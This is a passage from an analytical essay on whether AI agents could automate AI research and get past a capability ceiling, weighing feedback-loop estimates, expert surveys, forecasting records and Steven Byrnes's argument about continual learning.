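Their other inputs are uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the requirement would fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement again. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate suggests that the loop is probably too weak at present, but not by enough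 to be confident.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With the other values from Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that weak would mean that the same 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to believe engineers who say that AI has quadrupled their output.

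Naam also reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real research tasks that its agents can complete 80% of the time has stayed near 15 minutes. This is compatible with their 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because METR's estimates of the task lengths at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% and 80% of the time also differ by a factor of about ten. If Naam is right, the improvement on general tests has hardly carried over to reliable research work. The main doubt about this reading is whether the tasks stayed equally difficult, since researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

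### Reaching the same ceiling sooner

A strong feedback loop in AI research might not raise the ceiling. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a given ability, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could keep accelerating under a hard limit on capabilities. Each new model would then need less compute than the last without being better. Many changes to reinforcement-learning recipes likewise sped up learning without raising the level at which performance plateaued.

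The loop could also run out of easy improvements. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. And if AI improves only one of two processes that training requires, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

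Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy needs. AI could accelerate in the narrow abilities alone, because a program can quickly check whether code runs faster. A self-improving system might then become superb at mathematics and software but remain bad at judging designs and research questions. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. In their example, a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark score discovers an algorithm that learns from far less data.

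Compute may limit the loop too. Algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs the most, so better algorithms might do little for a developer who couldn't build larger models. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for other methods.

Anthropic argues that progress in AI doesn't require many great ideas. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. This is a good argument that AI can speed up progress within the current approach, but a much weaker argument that it can raise a ceiling, since a ceiling is the point at which that kind of work stops producing gains. Anthropic accepts that getting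 past such a limit might take a new idea, perhaps an architecture to replace the transformer, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

### How long a new idea would take

A new approach might arrive soon even if AI contributed nothing to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate the wait. The transformer is nine years old, so by that rule the median wait for an advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

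He also expects developers to adopt a new method quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist. Developers have little reason to risk a different approach while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then scaling would continue from where it left off.

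This is a strong reply to the claim that transformative AI must be decades away because it needs a new approach. It is a weaker reason to expect only a short delay, because nobody knows when a breakthrough will come. The rule that gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years also gives a 25% chance that it will take more than 27. The next advance as large as the transformer might also not provide the ability that language models lack.

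The claim that good proposals are already available is harder to judge. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, suggest that success reduces the supply. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread over keywords. The coefficient is 0 when attention is spread equally and close to 1 when a few keywords get nearly all of it. It barely changed for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Of the moves researchers made between subfields, 54% were into AI.

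Lu and colleagues also counted ideas. They treated a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose to a new high and then fell below the level their fitted curve predicted. It fell further after the transformer than after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom. They say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim about language models.

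These data describe the vocabulary of published papers, which is an indirect measure of the ideas a laboratory could try. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, notes that researchers can develop new methods with familiar words, that the study can't isolate the transformer as the cause, and that it misses unpublished industrial research. A narrower field can also contain more unusual work than before. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%, so the share of other papers fell from 60% to about 45%, but their number still increased if the total grew by more than a third. Neural networks were themselves a minority interest for decades before they became dominant.

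Lu and colleagues agree with Alexander that the early work behind the next breakthrough almost certainly exists already, but they differ on whether anyone can recognise it. Neither citation patterns nor peer review reliably shows which line of research will start the next cycle, so developers would have to test many candidates. Some of those might look good only at large scale, as longer outputs and larger batches did in reinforcement learning.

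AI agents could make such a search take much less human work, because they can build and run experiments without help. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped reasonable ideas after small, weak tests, and a search run that way could miss a method that starts slowly. People could prevent this by setting a minimum size for each test, which would use more compute, but they still wouldn't know which of a thousand candidates deserved a large run.

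Developers could measure this ability before any plateau arrives. For each change that raises the highest score a model can reach, rather than only how fast it learns, they could record whether a person or an agent proposed it and who decided to keep testing it. They could also repeat the shadow experiments with each new generation of models. If agents proposed a growing share of these changes, and experts began to accept the agents' answers to open questions, a plateau elsewhere would probably be temporary. If models levelled off while agents did nearly all the engineering, and several years of that work produced only cheaper versions of the same models, the current approach would have reached its limit before its models could help find a replacement for it.

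## Expert opinion and the case for permanent gaps

If AI agents can do the engineering in AI research but can't supply the ideas, they may never find a way past a ceiling. So it matters whether the current approach has a permanent gap, and many researchers think it does. In a survey published in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. But the survey didn't ask where language models would stop improving, and forecasters have often underestimated these models. The most detailed argument for a permanent gap is that language models can't keep learning after training, as people do. This argument may be right, but apparently nobody has run the experiment that would test it most directly.

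### What the surveys asked

The survey was part of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academic and 19% corporate. 76% of respondents said that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

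The survey question covered all current AI approaches, not only language models, and "scaling" can mean several things. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* takes it to mean adding more computing power and data. A respondent who read it that way could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a transformer with a better training method. Reinforcement learning on hard problems was just becoming such a method when the survey came out. AGI is also a higher threshold than automated AI research, so the 76% could be right even if language models automate that research.

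The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel found current systems weak at long-term planning, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world. The panel also found that these systems couldn't learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members take the work seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). But LEAP uses the term "expert" broadly. Only 63 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, and the others were economists, people from industry and think tank researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

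The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

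The same experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of having an impact by 2040 at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Comparing this average with the medians for office work is rough, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it is good at every office job. The experts weren't asked which kind of AI would do it, so their answers don't show whether they expect a low ceiling for language models or slow progress in general.

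### How earlier forecasts turned out

The spring 2026 survey also asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median forecast for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was nearly all the progress the experts had expected for the year, with more than seven months left. The date they gave for an eight-hour horizon implied a doubling about every two years from the 1.5-hour starting point, although the horizon had been doubling every few months. They may have expected a sudden slowdown, but they could have given the same answer out of caution about a fast trend.

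The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 paper which found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the dates they predict for AGI are too late, because models have improved faster on benchmarks than in real work.

People who specialise in forecasting AGI have changed their minds in both directions. FutureSearch recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 given Anthropic's rapid progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows only one forecaster, Benjamin Todd, moving his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who move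 together are probably reacting to the same few models, and perhaps to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates. The reasons for doubt about language models deserve more weight than the forecasters' dates.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The newsletter Transformer describes his alternative in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. It would compress what it observes into an abstract summary and predict how that summary changes, rather than predict every word or pixel. A second system would act and learn from the results. A robot using an early version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands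 to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea.

Much of the case rests on how little experience people need to learn a skill. The article compares its writer, who learned to drive in about 50 hours, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. But the writer already had years of experience seeing and moving, and Waymo's system isn't a language model. A poor grasp of the physical world would limit robots and laboratory work much more than software research. LeCun's argument matters most for AI research if planning a long project requires the same kind of model of cause and effect as understanding the physical world. Transformer notes that leading language models are getting better at such planning but are often unreliable on long tasks.

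Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." This view of where progress will come from is close to the AI100 panel's verdict. It doesn't imply that the next advance is far away or will replace the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

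Thane Ruthenis, who published a "bear case" on AI progress in 2025, expects the decisive advance to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour, probably in the 2030s. He compares this to the car, which nobody invented by improving horses. Critics replied that machine learning has mostly advanced through many small improvements. At the time, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun had cut training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations. The two views are compatible, because a technology with a different origin can overtake the old one gradually, and early cars were only a little better than horses. A language model that automated AI research without any new idea would refute Ruthenis's prediction. But he allowed that the new idea might be a slight change to the LLM architecture, which makes the prediction hard to refute, because almost any improved model has some slight change.

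### Byrnes's revised claim

In 2023, Steven Byrnes predicted in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that language models would level off before they became transformative. Since his note of June 2026 he has claimed only a permanent gap, so a rising trend is no longer evidence against him. METR's time horizon could keep doubling for another ten years without models gaining the missing abilities. The new claim is also harder to test. His comparison with chess engines works because we can name something they never get better at, such as sports trivia. Language models have improved at many things they used to fail at, including hard mathematics, hacking and games without instructions. To support the comparison, Byrnes has to name an important ability that does not improve from one generation of models to the next.

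Even if Byrnes is right, transformative AI need not be far away. He thinks 10 or 20 years would be more than enough for someone to invent and scale up a different technique, and that with better algorithms the compute used for GPT-4, or much less, would be plenty. In 2023 he declined to explain what language models lack because he feared helping people build dangerous AI sooner, but he has since described one missing ability in detail.

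### Learning after training

That ability is continual learning, which Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, distinguishes from keeping track of information. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started with random weights and updated them after its games, building each new skill on earlier ones until it played at expert level. People do something similar when they spend 20 years mastering a field. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so from then on it can draw only on those weights and its context, the text in front of it, including any notes it has written.

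Byrnes doubts that a model can learn how to learn by imitating people who learn. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn an Atari game over a million steps and learns to predict its moves, and we then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play as well as the program it watched, but to keep improving as that program does, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights.

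A reader objected that current models also learn by reinforcement, which isn't imitation. Byrnes conceded that he had mixed several of his beliefs together. Another reader suggested that Byrnes was really objecting to the transformer itself, and a thought experiment in the same discussion supports that reading.

Suppose a developer removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through that chain in one pass through its layers, because its weights contain nothing about the subject. He thinks its own notes would not help, because on the next pass they would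 be as unintelligible to the model as the textbooks. A human student also cannot follow the books at first, but weeks of study change her brain until she can.

The best reply in the discussion is that notes can shorten the chain. The model writes down what its last layers work out on one pass, and its first layers read that text on the next. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, such as analogies with things it already knows, and to look for another explanation when one fails. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain explanations, and that no text could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model with no previous exposure to linear algebra.

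Byrnes claims more in that answer than he can show. The proofs about written reasoning establish that a transformer can carry out long chains of dependent steps if it writes them down. Byrnes accepts this but says a model could follow such steps without understanding them. The disagreement is then about how many new concepts, each built on the last, a model can absorb from text in one pass. Nobody has measured that number, and it might grow with better models.

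He offers suggestive evidence from current systems. Developers still spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data. People doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models also do worse on unusual private code with many interlocking parts. He adds that mathematicians seem to agree models haven't invented useful new ways of framing problems. Either a permanent gap or an ordinary weakness that is slowly shrinking would explain all of this.

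### Substitutes for continual learning

Language models might be able to automate most AI research, the threshold that matters most here, without continual learning. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that AI research already has well-developed theory in statistics, optimisation and reinforcement learning, and that a lot of progress remains possible without deeply new concepts. If that is right, models with the gap Byrnes describes would get stuck only if the next important idea required a new field.

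Others think longer contexts and better notes will be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that they will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" as models learn to use them. It also describes a failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignored. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a coding model that undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for it. A better summary could prevent that mistake, but Patel doubts that text can convey everything people learn from practice, since nobody learns the saxophone from written notes.

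Patel also thinks missing abilities explain why companies have been slow to adopt AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he dismisses the idea that new technology simply takes time to spread. The freelance-work results partly support him, but they don't show that the missing ability is continual learning.

A model may not learn from its own mistakes, but developers can also train its successor on records of them. By one rough estimate, a gigawatt of computing capacity could generate 300 trillion tokens in three months. That is enough for nearly a billion practice tasks, with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each, and far more tasks than people could write by hand. Models would have to produce most of the tasks and check the answers, which is difficult in subjects without a clear right answer. Retraining every few months is also slow for a customer whose private project changes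 every week, but it might be enough for an AI company whose agents work on its own research.

Anthropic's leaders are fairly confident that continual learning will be solved soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei thinks the problem will turn out to be easier than it seems, while Patel and Sutskever see it as a major bottleneck. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but people can't score that prediction unless they agree on what "satisfying" means.

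### What experiments have measured

Researchers have begun to combine in-context learning with learning in the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that no leading model's weights keep changing after release, but argues that recent papers may bring continual learning of this kind closer. The usual danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older skills.

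*Learning, Fast and Slow* reports an experiment in which a model learns quickly through its context and slowly through its weights. Task details from written feedback go into the context, so the weights need to change less. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the training samples that reinforcement learning alone needed for the same result, and it levelled off at a higher level of performance. The trained models' output probabilities stayed up to 70% closer to the original model's, and the models adapted better to a second task. These results weaken the claim that forgetting must prevent continual learning, but they don't show a model building a new field of knowledge, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

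Another method, Doc-to-LoRA from Sakana AI, uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of additional weights, without the usual training process. A reader offered it as evidence against Byrnes, who replied that it wasn't "real" continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agree with Byrnes on one point, that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing the context.

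A direct test of his argument about imitation would cost quite little. Researchers could train a transformer on the early part of a game-playing program's record, while the program is still improving, and see whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything it had observed. One reader later agreed that he had misread a graph in an existing paper as showing this result. The program in that paper had probably kept improving in parts of the training data that the graph didn't show. The same reader mentioned OmniRL, which learns some unfamiliar tasks with fixed weights but did no better on them than a good conventional program.

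Evidence on sample efficiency is somewhat more favorable to language models. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show that a frozen model can learn a simple new environment quickly. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person encounters while growing up, and the best reached about GPT-2's level of linguistic competence. That level is low by current standards, but it suggests that developers have used so much training data partly because so much was available. Neither result shows that a model can become an expert in an unfamiliar subject after a month of work.

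### What each side would accept as refutation

In 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlini asked sceptics to commit in advance to something language models would never do. From about 2018 to 2021 he had made the mistake of thinking these models were toys, and he doubted that predicting the next token could ever produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He lists other supposed limits that models had already partly overcome, such as being unable to learn a new task from a handful of examples. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also considers a stall the less likely scenario.

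Carlini's list shows that people are bad at guessing limits, but limits may still exist. His own last candidate for a limit was the ability to generate new knowledge, which he admitted was hard to define because most new things apply old ideas to different problems. Models have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. These proofs are new knowledge in the ordinary sense, but a sceptic can say that they only recombine existing concepts.

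Byrnes has used this kind of reply. Someone pointed out that ten years earlier, his argument would have seemed to rule out models doing software tasks that take a person eight hours. He answered that such tasks require no real learning from a model that has seen so much code. A person who had read code day and night for a century, he said, could do them too. He may be right, but if he counts every task a model completes as recombination after the fact, no success can refute him. The linear-algebra experiment is better because he predicted the result in advance.

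That experiment would be expensive and hard to interpret. A developer would have to pre-train a model from scratch without much of modern physics, statistics and machine learning, and a failure might only show that the model was weak. Researchers could instead write a textbook for an invented branch of mathematics and ask questions that depend on two, five or ten layers of new concepts. If larger models and longer reasoning kept increasing the number of layers a model could handle without changing its weights, Byrnes's argument would fail. If only training on the textbook increased it, he would be right that the weights have to change. Both sides would need to agree beforehand that the invented subject was new enough.

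Optimists can also shift the standard, by counting only the tests that models pass. In 2025, a sceptic suggested three tests that go beyond questions with easily checked answers: playing new games against average people, earning money on freelance sites, and completing a degree at a remote university. Models have since done very well at one set of new games, but they have completed only about one in six projects in a test of freelance work. Anyone who cites the games as evidence that models have passed a supposed limit should also count the failed projects. The third test comes closest to measuring continual learning, but a degree takes years, and a model would be long out of date by the time it graduated.

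Both sides could also claim that the same system proved them right. Byrnes expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, in the form of ordinary code that updates a network's weights. If a developer added such code to a transformer and it then automated AI research, he could say that language models alone had failed, and an optimist could say that they had needed only a small addition. The size of the addition would matter more than whether the result still counted as a language model. A company could test how much was missing by recording the research problems its agents fail and checking which ones the next model solves after training on that record. If routine retraining fixed most of them, the gap would cause delays of a few months at a time but would not keep models below the threshold for automated research. If there were a ceiling below that threshold, each retrained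 model would solve the old problems but get stuck again whenever the research needed another new concept.
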